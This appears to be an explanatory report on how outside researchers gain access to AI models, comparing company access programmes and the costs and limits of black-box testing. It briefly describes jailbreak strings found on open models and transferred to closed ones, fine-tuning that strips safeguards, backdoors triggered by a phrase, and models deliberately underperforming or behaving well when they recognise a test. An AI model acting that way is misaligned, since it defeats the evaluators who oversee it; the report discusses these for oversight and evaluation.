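# Researcher access to AI models, and the risk that companies withhold it from critics

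## What is research access to an AI model, and who controls it?

Research access to an AI model is the ability to study it by running it on chosen inputs, examining its internal workings, or reading the data and documents behind it. University researchers, journalists, non-profit groups and government institutes seek this access to find out what a model can do, what harm it may cause and whether its maker describes it accurately. The models they study are mostly large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude keep the weights of their main models on servers they control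 and sell the use of those models, so outsiders have to go through the company to study them. A company that both develops a model and decides who may use it in this way is called a provider.

### Closed models, open weights and accounts

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the provider's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download and then run without the provider's continuing consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists degrees of access within both categories, from Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use at all, through Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which customers use over the internet, to models whose makers publish weights, training data and code. Most open-weight releases are less open than that. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without the training code.

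Not everyone has the hardware to run a model with open weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines takes at least eight high-end graphics chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. Renting hardware is often easier. Researchers who download the weights have a version that stays the same and that the developer cannot take back.

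To use a closed model, a user registers for an account, accepts the provider's terms, and sends every prompt through a login that the provider can monitor, limit or close. Users usually reach the model through either a chat window designed for people or an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts and receive outputs, usually for a fee per token. In early 2025, according to Solaiman and colleagues, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens sent to GPT-4 and $30 per million tokens returned.

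An account matters more for studying an AI model than for studying a social network. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that leading models require an account, unlike search engines, and that their outputs are not publicly visible, unlike posts on many social platforms. Even with an account, researchers see only the responses to their own prompts, while other users' conversations sit in the company's logs.

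*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) gives an example of a question that outside researchers can't answer without usage data. A project that tested leading chatbots on US elections found that they often produced false information, including wrong polling places. Soon afterwards, Google stopped Gemini from responding to election questions. Whether this did more to prevent misinformation than to block useful help depends on how many people were asking Gemini about elections, and Google had published no such data.

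### The ladder of access

Researchers have different levels of access to AI models. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) divides access into sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and obtaining background information such as training data. Access ranges from what the public product allows to what the company's own employees have.

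The most limited form of access is the chat window, where a researcher uses the same product as the public, including its hidden instructions and filters. This suits questions about people, such as whether talking with a chatbot changes what users believe. An API gives researchers more access because they can use a program to send thousands of prompts with small variations. They can then test, for example, whether a model treats one religious group differently from another. Abid and colleagues found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis at Oxford, lists their work among several API studies as evidence that a closed model can still support a good deal of research.

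The next kind of access is to token probabilities. At each step a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but the text shows only the token that was chosen. With the probabilities, a researcher can measure how plausible a word is to the model, even if the model would never write it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" is unlikely but physically possible, while "water" is impossible. A model whose text is consistent with the physical world should give "leaves" the higher probability, but its top guess alone can't show whether it does. Asking the model how likely each word is doesn't solve this, because its answer may not match the probabilities it computes. Some APIs return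 probabilities for the tokens they output, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1 that let researchers look up tokens of their own choosing.

Fine-tuning is additional training on examples that the researcher supplies. Some providers sell it through the API, which lets researchers test whether a model's safeguards survive further training. Often they do not, and Longpre and colleagues cite several groups that removed them by fine-tuning through the providers' own interfaces.

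Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between prompt and output. They can provide evidence of information the model holds but does not express. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, an open research group, told Shevlane about training small classifiers to detect qualities such as rudeness from the activations of successive layers of a GPT-style model. The classifiers performed better at deeper layers until the last, where their performance collapsed. Researchers could not have run that experiment on GPT-3 through its API, which returned no activations. Access to the weights also lets researchers alter a model, for instance by setting one component to zero to test whether a given behaviour depends on it.

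With the training data, a researcher can investigate whether a model worked out the solution to a problem or had already seen it in training. Company staff can answer questions that outsiders would otherwise have to guess at. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication, from several credible sources, that the model had received no such training. Staff can also say whether the company's own tests came out differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes formal access levels for evaluators and mentions a case in which OpenAI attested to METR, an outside evaluation group, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

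A researcher's level of access depends largely on their employer. Bucknall and Trager examined 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023. Of the 37 by researchers at private firms, 26 used only models their own firm had built. Of the 18 by academics, one used only in-house models, ten used open-source models and five used an API. The search started from the publications of five AI laboratories, so the sample leans towards industry, but I expect this to affect the totals more than the difference between industry and academia.

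### From downloads to the API

Until about 2019, AI researchers usually published their models along with their papers. Shevlane writes that they uploaded code and weights to sites such as GitHub so that others could check the reported performance and build on the work. OpenAI departed from this practice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and held back the larger ones for fear that people would use them for fake news, impersonation by email or automated abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

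Before releasing the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI chose four institutions to study it under negotiated legal agreements, through a secure interface, or both. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), written mostly by OpenAI staff, describes their research on disinformation, extremist misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. Other researchers could wait for the release or rebuild the model themselves, as some students did. The company found little evidence of misuse.

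In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API while keeping the weights private. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for its research, the models were too large for most people to run, and it could respond to misuse by adjusting access, which it could not do with an open model. At first, customers needed approval. The academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants, took a very limited number of researchers, and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. By November 2021, researchers in supported countries could sign up without approval, but they still could not download the weights.

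*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that keeping a model on the developer's server is safer than publishing its weights. Anyone who has the weights can change the model as well as use it, and can retrain it until its safeguards are gone. Publishing only part of the software does not solve the problem, because no amount of information permits the good uses and rules out the bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that made it produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction. A developer also cannot recall what it has published. If the model stays on a server, people can use it without getting what they would need to copy or alter it, and the developer can screen users, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw a capability that proves dangerous.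 OpenAI (2024) later reported that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running the weights on their own hardware.

A developer can use every one of those powers against critics as well as hackers. Shevlane considered the objection that the arrangement concentrates power in developers with a commercial interest, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, including a minimum of access for outside researchers. The danger of misuse is a reason to control access to a powerful model, but it does not follow that the company whose model is under study should control it. OpenAI had motives besides safety. It put revenue first in its own list of reasons, and Shevlane's thesis, which draws on 42 interviews, describes the GPT-3 API as a product of the company's commercial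 incentives.

### Staff, invited evaluators and uninvited researchers

Company staff have the deepest access but the least freedom, since their employer can set their tasks and decide what they publish. Invited evaluators are outsiders chosen by the company, often to test a model before release. They may see things the public cannot, but Charnock and colleagues report that they often get limited access, limited information and days rather than weeks to work. Uninvited researchers use models that are publicly sold or free to download. They choose their own questions but, with closed models, usually have lower levels of access. Researcher access programmes fall between these two arrangements, since applicants propose their own projects and the company chooses who receives free credits or other access.

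Critique of a model is independent when the provider does not decide its subject, method or publication. A study that clears a model can be independent, and so can one that uses free credits, provided the researcher chose the question and the tests and published without asking permission. The work of an evaluator who may publish freely, but only about tests the provider selected, falls short. A paying customer's work may also fall short, because rules against prompting a model for harmful material let the provider decide how far a study of that material can go.

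### Four points of control

A provider can exercise control at admission, through its terms, over continued access, and at publication.

Admission means deciding who gets an account, a grant of credits or early access. In GPT-3's first months, personal contact seems to have helped. Shevlane saw one researcher complain on Twitter about having no access, then thank OpenAI's chief technology officer the next day for granting it. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved an applicant's chances, while people without connections might get no reply. They based this on informal discussion among colleagues and did not measure acceptance rates.

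The terms of access set out what an admitted researcher may do. A usage policy lists acceptable and unacceptable uses, and breaking it also breaks the terms of service, so the provider can close the account or go to court. Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws. Quotas also limit what researchers can do. An interviewee told Shevlane that one academic group with free GPT-3 access became OpenAI's third-biggest customer for a couple of weeks, and that the company had to talk to the group about the cost of its experiments.

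Researchers can lose access to a model when the provider suspends them or retires the model. Researchers compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, and Michaelov and colleagues note that neither version is still available, so nobody can repeat the work. The possibility of losing access can matter even if a provider never cuts anyone off. The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised the concern that auditors with early access might expect to lose it if they shared unflattering outputs, and proposed that a neutral board choose who gets access.

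Companies can control publication directly by contract, for instance through the non-disclosure agreements that Charnock and colleagues list among the safeguards for deeper access. Their control over other researchers is indirect, since a researcher may hold back a critical paper for fear of losing an account or being sued. Open weights remove most of this leverage because the company cannot cut off access to a downloaded model by closing an account, although the licence still binds whoever downloaded it.

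## What do the companies' researcher access programmes offer, and on what terms?

OpenAI and Anthropic each give outside researchers free API credits to study the company's models. Both also run larger programmes for scientists using the models in other research, such as analysing genomes or writing proofs. These larger programmes are of little help to someone measuring how often a chatbot gives false medical advice, because that requires API access.

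### OpenAI's Researcher Access Program

On its grants portal, OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in API credits to study the responsible deployment of AI, ways to reduce its risks, and its effects on society. The credits last 12 months and work on any of OpenAI's publicly available models, so they pay for access that any customer can buy.

According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must have an active affiliation with a university or other research organisation, or with a nonprofit that does research. They must also work in a country where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI says it especially wants to support people with little money or institutional backing, but the affiliation rule excludes freelance journalists and self-employed testers.

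OpenAI reviews applications every March, June, September and December, and credits arrive four to six weeks after each review ends. Someone who applies at the beginning of April may be unable to start until July or August, unless they pay for the first experiments themselves. Researchers who need more than the first grant have to apply again and describe their progress. They can't take their credits with them if they move to another university.

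OpenAI itself decides which proposals to accept. It checks whether a proposal is relevant and fits the programme's "objectives and research priorities", and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. The topics on its portal include fairness, misuse, robustness, interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims that people intended). OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* leaves out robustness and interpretability but adds economic effects and the way people interact with AI. Several of these topics could lead to criticism of OpenAI, which asks, for example, how people could misuse its API. On the portal, OpenAI calls the questions illustrative and welcomes proposals on others. The published topics wouldn't exclude a critic, but applicants can't see how OpenAI's staff weigh one proposal against another.

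OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about whether unsuccessful applicants get an answer. In the FAQ, OpenAI tells applicants to expect an email once it has reviewed their application, but in its *Sharing & publication policy* it writes that it will contact only those it selects. The policy is probably the older text, since it still includes suggested wording for authors who wrote with GPT-3. Neither page includes an offer to explain rejections.

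Under the same policy, OpenAI welcomes research on its API, especially work on weaknesses, safety problems and bias, and does not ask to approve papers in advance. It may want to publicise some of them. For papers about security or misuse, it "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users", and it asks researchers to report any safety or security problem immediately. OpenAI does not define "appropriate actions", which would include fixing the flaw and might include suspending the account of the researcher who found it.

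A grant also doesn't exempt researchers from the usage policy. This complicates research on misuse, which OpenAI lists as a topic, because testing whether a model will help with something forbidden often means asking it to. Researchers who receive a warning or lose their account can appeal through OpenAI's help centre, but the programme's pages set no deadline for an answer and mention no outside reviewer. When Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI during their 2024 study to ask about research exemptions from the usage policy, they got no response.

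### Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program

Anthropic's programme has a narrower subject and a faster schedule. According to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), it gives free API credits for work on AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers "high priority", though the page does not list those topics. Researchers in other fields have to buy their credits.

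Anthropic's staff evaluate applications on the first Monday of each month. Successful applicants get $1,000 in credits, or more in rare cases. The application form asks about the team and its research topic. Anthropic does not mention institutional affiliation as a condition, so independent researchers seem to have a better chance of qualifying there than at OpenAI. Applicants in countries where Claude is unavailable can't take part.

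Anthropic notifies only the applicants it approves and expects the rest to treat silence as rejection. It reserves the right to reject an application for any reason and does not explain its decisions. Rejected applicants may reapply after a significant time has passed.

The credits cover the standard models only. Anthropic keeps unreleased models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", which are outside the programme, and it does not offer fine-tuning through its own API. Retired models have a separate request form, and Anthropic grants these requests in special cases and charges its normal prices.

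Anthropic says participants must follow its usage policy even when red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its flaws) or jailbreaking (getting a model to bypass its safeguards). Its enforcement team acts when the share of an organisation's prompts that break the rules reaches a threshold not given on the page. Anthropic recommends that a research group share one account, so one member's jailbreak tests count towards the threshold for everybody on it.

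Anthropic offers red teamers two other routes. Its bug bounty programme rewards people who find jailbreaks, and researchers who already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee can get an exemption from the usage policy. The employee starts an internal approval process, and Anthropic labels the researcher's account as exempt if the request is approved.

The collaborator exemption is the programme's most important term for anyone worried that critics will be denied access. Anthropic offers it because it accepts that some good research breaks its usage policy. Only people whom someone at the company already knows and works with can ask for it. This restriction is sensible for security, since an employee can vouch that requests for dangerous material are really research. But a researcher who has a hostile relationship with the company, or no contacts there, cannot apply for the exemption.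 Anthropic publishes this condition, whereas Longpre and colleagues had only an impression that contacts helped at OpenAI.

Companies can relax their rules for strangers when they choose to. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, describes an example. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere supplied special versions of their APIs for a public red-teaming event, with high usage limits and no bans for inappropriate prompts. The 2,244 people who attended used secure laptops and followed a process for disclosing what they found. The organisers controlled the room and the machines, which is much harder when researchers work from home.

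### Fellowships and early access

Some researchers get more support than a grant of credits, in exchange for a closer relationship with the company. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives outside researchers a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and mentoring from OpenAI staff. Applicants need letters of reference, and fellows have to produce a paper, benchmark, dataset or similar output by the end. Fellows do not get access to internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), so they have more time and money than grant holders but roughly the same access to the company's models.

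OpenAI has also let safety researchers apply to use models before their release. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024), which covered o3-mini among other models, allowed participants to use the models only for safety research. OpenAI could read their prompts and the models' answers to enforce the terms. It could also end access without notice, so a critic who depended on the access could lose it in the middle of an experiment. The terms did not require researchers to give OpenAI feedback or get its approval for their papers.

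OpenAI's newest scheme places outside evaluators inside the company. According to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, its terms are much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had said he would grant.

### What other companies offered in 2024

Two comparisons from 2024 covered more companies. In March, Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven developers. They credited Meta with researcher access because it had released the weights of Llama 2, and described Anthropic's offer as a limited early access programme. They found no programme at Google, Inflection or Midjourney. Harrington and Vermeulen updated the comparison in August and left out Meta because anyone could download its model. The table follows their detailed listing.

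| Company | Programme for outside researchers, August 2024 | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | API credits; decisions within four to six weeks; no reply to rejected applicants |
| Anthropic | Yes | $1,000 in API credits for safety and alignment; monthly decisions |
| Cohere | Yes | Grants and model access for work leading to a peer-reviewed publication; no stated review time |
| Google | No | Paid API and a free chatbot |
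| Inflection | No | Paid API |
| Midjourney | No | Paid image generator with no API; rules against automated use |

The study's main text lists Inflection among the companies with subsidised access, but its detailed listing records no such access for the company. Neither comparison included Mistral or xAI.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, had perhaps the most welcoming terms for critics. Its access programme covered topics including toxicity, hallucinations (confident false statements) and adversarial testing, in which researchers try to provoke failures. Its usage policy, as Longpre and colleagues quote it, allowed deliberate attacks on the model as long as researchers reported any output that broke the rules and used that output only to document the attack. The permission applied to everyone, so testers did not need a sponsor inside the company.

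In 2024 researchers could also get credits through the US government. The National Science Foundation's pilot of the National AI Research Resource distributed computing power and model access that companies had donated. The foundation chose the researchers, but the donors set the topics. OpenAI gave up to $1.25 million in credits, of which $1 million was for safety, evaluation and the study of social effects. Microsoft gave $20 million in computing credits and access to models including GPT-4. Anthropic's donation was for ten researchers working on climate change and excluded research on Claude itself.

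Since then, Anthropic has turned its limited early access into a regular programme, which it revised substantially in July 2024. OpenAI changed its programme and reopened applications in February 2025. Its applicants used to get a decision within four to six weeks and now wait for a quarterly review, although the FAQ suggests that rejected applicants can now expect an email. Neither programme has added a usage policy exemption that unconnected researchers can apply for. The largest change is in a different area, where scientists who use AI as a tool can now get free access.

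### Free AI for scientists

In July 2026, OpenAI promised 100,000 academics free access to its most advanced models (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026). The company wanted to speed up work in mathematics, engineering and the sciences, from testing hypotheses to preparing grant applications. It presented the offer as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research through 2027.

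The first round offered each participant access that Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* compares to a year of ChatGPT Pro, which costs $2,400 at the list price of $200 a month. A successful applicant could also bring in four colleagues. By 10 August, more than 13,000 people had applied for up to 65,000 seats, and OpenAI said it would fill the first 10,000 by lottery.

OpenAI raised the target to 200,000 researchers in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, published on 16 November. The next round offered 50,000 grants, first come, first served, with the cheaper Plus subscription for the recipient and up to two collaborators. The current rules, in *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, admit faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have published within the past three years in biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering,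 mathematics or physics. Most scholars who study AI's effects on people, such as sociologists, political scientists and legal academics, don't qualify unless they also publish in one of those fields.

Computer scientists who study language models can apply to OpenAI's programme, but it gives them ChatGPT, a product designed for people to chat with. The programme did not include API credits at launch, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers*, and Axios points out that it does not provide model weights and training data, the main request of people who study AI.

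Anthropic made a similar offer in August. *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announces 10,000 seats for scientists, with the standard subscription free and a version with five times the usage limits for $15 a month. The head of a research group applies, and the group can manage up to 25 seats itself, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic abre 10.000 cupos gratuitos y rebajados de Claude para científicos*. Anthropic keeps some restrictions on biology and drug development and says it is working on controlled access to stronger models for life scientists, similar to the vetted tiers (less restricted versions for users a company has verified) for security specialists.

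For projects that need more API credits, Anthropic runs AI for Science. Diario TI reports grants of up to $50,000 per project, fifty times the usual amount for safety researchers. The rules Anthropic published in February 2026 set heavier conditions than those on the safety programme's page. Recipients allow Anthropic to use their names, photographs and voices in its advertising, worldwide and forever, without payment. They also give it a perpetual, irrevocable licence to train models on everything they send and receive with the credits, and must take part in surveys and interviews. Anthropic picks recipients at its sole discretion on the first Monday of each month, after checking that a project would not help anyone cause biological harm.

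By default, OpenAI does not train on what academics enter into its free accounts, but it may study how they use ChatGPT and combine this with public data about them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) describes an analysis by OpenAI's economists of how more than 1,800 researchers used ChatGPT during the summer pilot. Those surveyed estimated that the same work would have taken almost twice as long without AI, and OpenAI published the finding along with its plan to expand the programme. These programmes give the company evidence about its product, which is nearly the opposite of outsiders examining the company.

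OpenAI used a lottery and then a queue to select scientists, and wrote that its strategy "is not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". But applicants who want to study OpenAI's own models must persuade the company that their proposal fits its priorities.

### The Economic Research Exchange

OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange gives economists some of the usage data that outsiders normally lack. OpenAI (2026) called for proposals in June, with a deadline of 5 July and decisions by the end of that month. Each project receives $25,000 for the lead researchers and $7,500 a month for an assistant, so a one-year study would get $115,000 if the monthly payment lasts throughout. Researchers also get approved data about how people use OpenAI's products, under a non-disclosure agreement, but the data never include conversations.

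The money and data are much better than anything in the credit programmes, and some of the research questions are uncomfortable for OpenAI. The company asks who is not benefiting from AI, which jobs AI displaces, and whether it concentrates markets in a few firms. Researchers design and analyse their studies independently, and they or their assistants do the work without relying on OpenAI's economists to prepare the data.

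OpenAI judges proposals partly by their relevance to its economists' priority questions. Researchers must share interim findings with the company and coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says the review is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are normal concerns for anyone who lends out confidential data. "Appropriate context" is vaguer, and a company could use it to ask for a softer conclusion.

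The call for proposals does not specify whether OpenAI can block a paper or only comment on it. The details would be in the contract that each researcher signs, and OpenAI describes the published terms as preliminary. Even if the review is light, a study under these rules would not be fully independent, because OpenAI helps to choose the subject and has a role in publication. The study may still be accurate and useful, particularly since no outsider could do this work without the data.

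### Why the companies limit access

Both companies say they receive too many applications to do more. Anthropic says it gets thousands a month, sometimes thousands in a single week, and that its limits keep a free programme sustainable. OpenAI cites a high volume of requests and says it is also concerned about fraud, which is why it checks applicants and their institutions.

These reasons justify some limits better than others. A company that receives thousands of applications can't write a personal letter to each applicant, but it could send a one-line email with a category such as "outside our topics" or "incomplete". The volume also explains why grants are small. If Anthropic gave $1,000 in credits to each of 2,000 applicants a month, the total would be $24 million a year at list price. That is a lot for a help-desk programme, but much less than the $250 million that OpenAI has set aside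 for outside research.

OpenAI's lottery for academics shows that a provider can verify people's identities and then ration access without ranking their research, so neither fraud nor the volume of applications explains why the company itself has to judge the topics. A lottery here would spend credits on weak proposals and pass over strong ones, and a company that pays for research can reasonably prefer work it expects to use. But a programme that favours such work will tend to fund the questions the company already has. Harrington and Vermeulen raise this concern about developers' programmes generally, and warn that companies can favour research that is less threatening to their business.

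Anthropic has a different reason for refusing to waive its usage policy. A researcher asking for instructions to build a weapon looks the same to its monitoring systems as a criminal doing so. The company therefore says it must balance supporting research against the safety and integrity of its systems. This is a good reason to review people before exempting them, but a weaker reason for accepting requests only through an employee, because universities or other outside bodies could also vouch for researchers.

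Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they disfavour critics when choosing applicants. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says on its programme pages how many grants it makes, what share of applications it accepts or which topics it turns down. Thousands of people have had no answer from Anthropic, so a critic who gets none cannot tell whether the criticism was a factor.

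## What can researchers find out with that access, and what stays out of reach?

A researcher with an ordinary account or a grant of credits has what researchers call black-box access to a closed model: they can send it prompts and read its answers. This lets them prove that the model sometimes does something harmful, but proving that it never does is much harder, and working out why it happens usually takes information that only the provider has.

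### What prompts and answers can prove

A single transcript can refute a company's claim that its model won't do something, and anyone with an account can try the same prompt. Researchers can also count how often a behaviour appears across a set of prompts, or make comparisons like the one that revealed anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. Bucknall and Trager found that most evaluations of models' abilities and safety in 2023 needed little more than the ability to collect many answers, preferably after fine-tuning the model for the purpose.

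Outsiders have found serious flaws this way. In one case, researchers used full access to an open-source model's internals to search for strings of text that would defeat its safeguards, then sent the same strings to closed models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts the results among the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. The strings look like gibberish, so people typing at a chatbot would be very unlikely to think of them. The researchers needed deep access to the open-source model, which was free, but they only needed to be able to send prompts to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

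Carlini and colleagues (2024) worked out details of a model's size and architecture from the token probabilities it returned. Charnock and colleagues cite this as a reason to be careful about giving evaluators such probabilities. It is also an example of outsiders finding a leak that a provider would want to know about.

Testing a model through its public interface also lets the tester examine what customers actually use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the least that any auditor should have. Unlike reading the company's documents, it lets auditors easily repeat their queries, use the same methods on any kind of model, and get results that reflect how the system behaves in practice.

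### What it costs to rule something out

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of question at a rate *r*. If a tester collects *n* independent answers, the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, the tester needs *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*) answers, which is roughly 3/*r* when *r* is small. If one in 10,000 answers is harmful, the tester therefore needs about 30,000 answers. A rate that low can still matter, since a product that answers a million such questions a day would give about 100 harmful answers.

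The cost depends mostly on the length of the answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists Astra, the company's strongest general model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for Fable. An exchange with a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer costs 2.4 cents.

Long tasks that take a model many steps cost far more. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $4.00 per task for Astra at its highest reasoning setting, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The table uses both figures.

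| How often the behaviour occurs | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost with short answers ($0.024 each) | Cost with long tasks ($4 each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $7.20 | $1,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $72 | $12,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $720 | $120,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $7,200 | $1.2 million |

A $1,000 grant from OpenAI or Anthropic pays for the 1-in-10,000 test if the answers are short, with $280 left over. Some of that would go on a second model to read the 30,000 answers, which are too many to mark by hand. Researchers who can wait for their results may pay less, as Anthropic lists a half-price rate for requests processed in batches. But if the model writes 2,000 tokens per answer, including its reasoning, the bill rises to about $2,500. For long tasks, the grant buys 250 attempts, which can reliably catch only behaviour that occurs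 more than about once in 80. With the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, at $1.01 per task, it buys 990 attempts, which can catch behaviour that occurs more than about once in 330.

These sums cover one behaviour in one model, and comparisons need far more data. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a researcher needs about 235,000 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a harmful answer is twice as common for one group of users as for another, say 2 in 10,000 against 1 in 10,000. At 2.4 cents each, the answers for both groups would cost roughly $11,300.

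More fundamentally, the rate applies only to prompts like the ones tested. A model with a backdoor, which misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, will look safe to a tester who never types that phrase, whether the tester collects 30,000 answers or 30 million. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Outsiders also lack usage data, so they can't check how closely their prompts resemble what real users ask.

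Token probabilities would let researchers do some of this with fewer queries. If a harmful answer nearly always begins with the same word, one query that returns that word's probability can replace thousands of samples. However, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can't get token probabilities while a model is reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. Developers can turn reasoning off in the smaller GPT-6 Luna, but a result for Luna may not hold for Astra.

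### Refusals, filters and hidden reasoning

A false negative is a test that misses a danger that exists. It can happen because the tester takes too few samples or because the model's safeguards are switched on. If a chatbot declines a researcher's request for help with a cyberattack, the researcher learns that the safeguard worked on that prompt, but not whether the model is capable of helping. This matters because someone may later find a way around the safeguard.

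To measure what a model can do, evaluators want a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests. They also want to turn off classifiers, the separate filters that screen prompts and answers. Ordinary accounts allow neither, and outsiders often can't tell which part of the system blocked a request.

Anthropic's newest general model, Fable 5.2, makes this harder because Anthropic automatically sends many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. A customer who asks Fable about these subjects may therefore be testing Opus. This has already complicated a public comparison. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because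 the leaderboard left out nine in which a fallback model was used. Testing the filtered system is the right way to find out how safe the product is, but it can give a falsely reassuring answer about how dangerous the underlying model would be if the filters failed.

Customers used to be able to get partly around a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, and Casper and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples can be enough. OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning on its self-service platform. In May 2026, it barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there from starting. In July it barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 it will accept no new jobs from the remaining customers. Since Anthropic's own API doesn't include fine-tuning, outsiders will soon have no ordinary way to test whether either company's safeguards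 still work after fine-tuning.

Hidden reasoning is another source of false negatives. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers generally don't show customers the raw text. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators who can read it can better tell a refusal, or a deliberately poor performance, from a real limit on the model's abilities. Reading it can also help show whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

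More access can also show that a model is less dangerous than earlier tests suggested. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with more time and context would rerun their tests and overestimate dangers less often. A provider that believes its model is safe can therefore benefit from letting outsiders examine it properly.

### Causes and training

Black-box experiments can show that a detail in the prompt changes the answer, but they are much less useful for finding out what in the model causes the change. Asking the model why is unreliable, since models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they made them, according to Casper and colleagues.

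A model's bias can come from the original training text or from the later training that turned the model into an assistant. To find out which, a researcher would compare the finished product with its base model, the version that existed before the later training. Bucknall and Trager recommend access to "model families", sets of models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning. If every member of the family has the bias except the one that skipped a stage of training, that stage is the likely cause. Harrington and Vermeulen surveyed six companies in 2024 and found that researchers often lacked access to base models, model families and the filters, and that the companies shared no information about usage trends.

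The leading developers also withheld their training data, for legal, reputational and competitive reasons. Some flaws are visible only in that data. Birhane and colleagues, and separately Thiel, had access to widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in them that others had overlooked. Researchers also need the data to check whether someone has planted poisoned examples in it and whether the developer used copyrighted work lawfully. A model's answers can raise suspicions on both points but rarely settle them.

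Limited access also affects which studies people attempt. Researchers told Bucknall and Trager that they had dropped some projects on behaviour found only in the most capable models because they couldn't get suitable access.

### Does looking inside find more?

Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that serious audits need two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine and alter everything inside the model, including its weights and activations. Outside-the-box access, as they call it, covers information about how the company built and deployed the model, such as code, data, documentation and internal test results.

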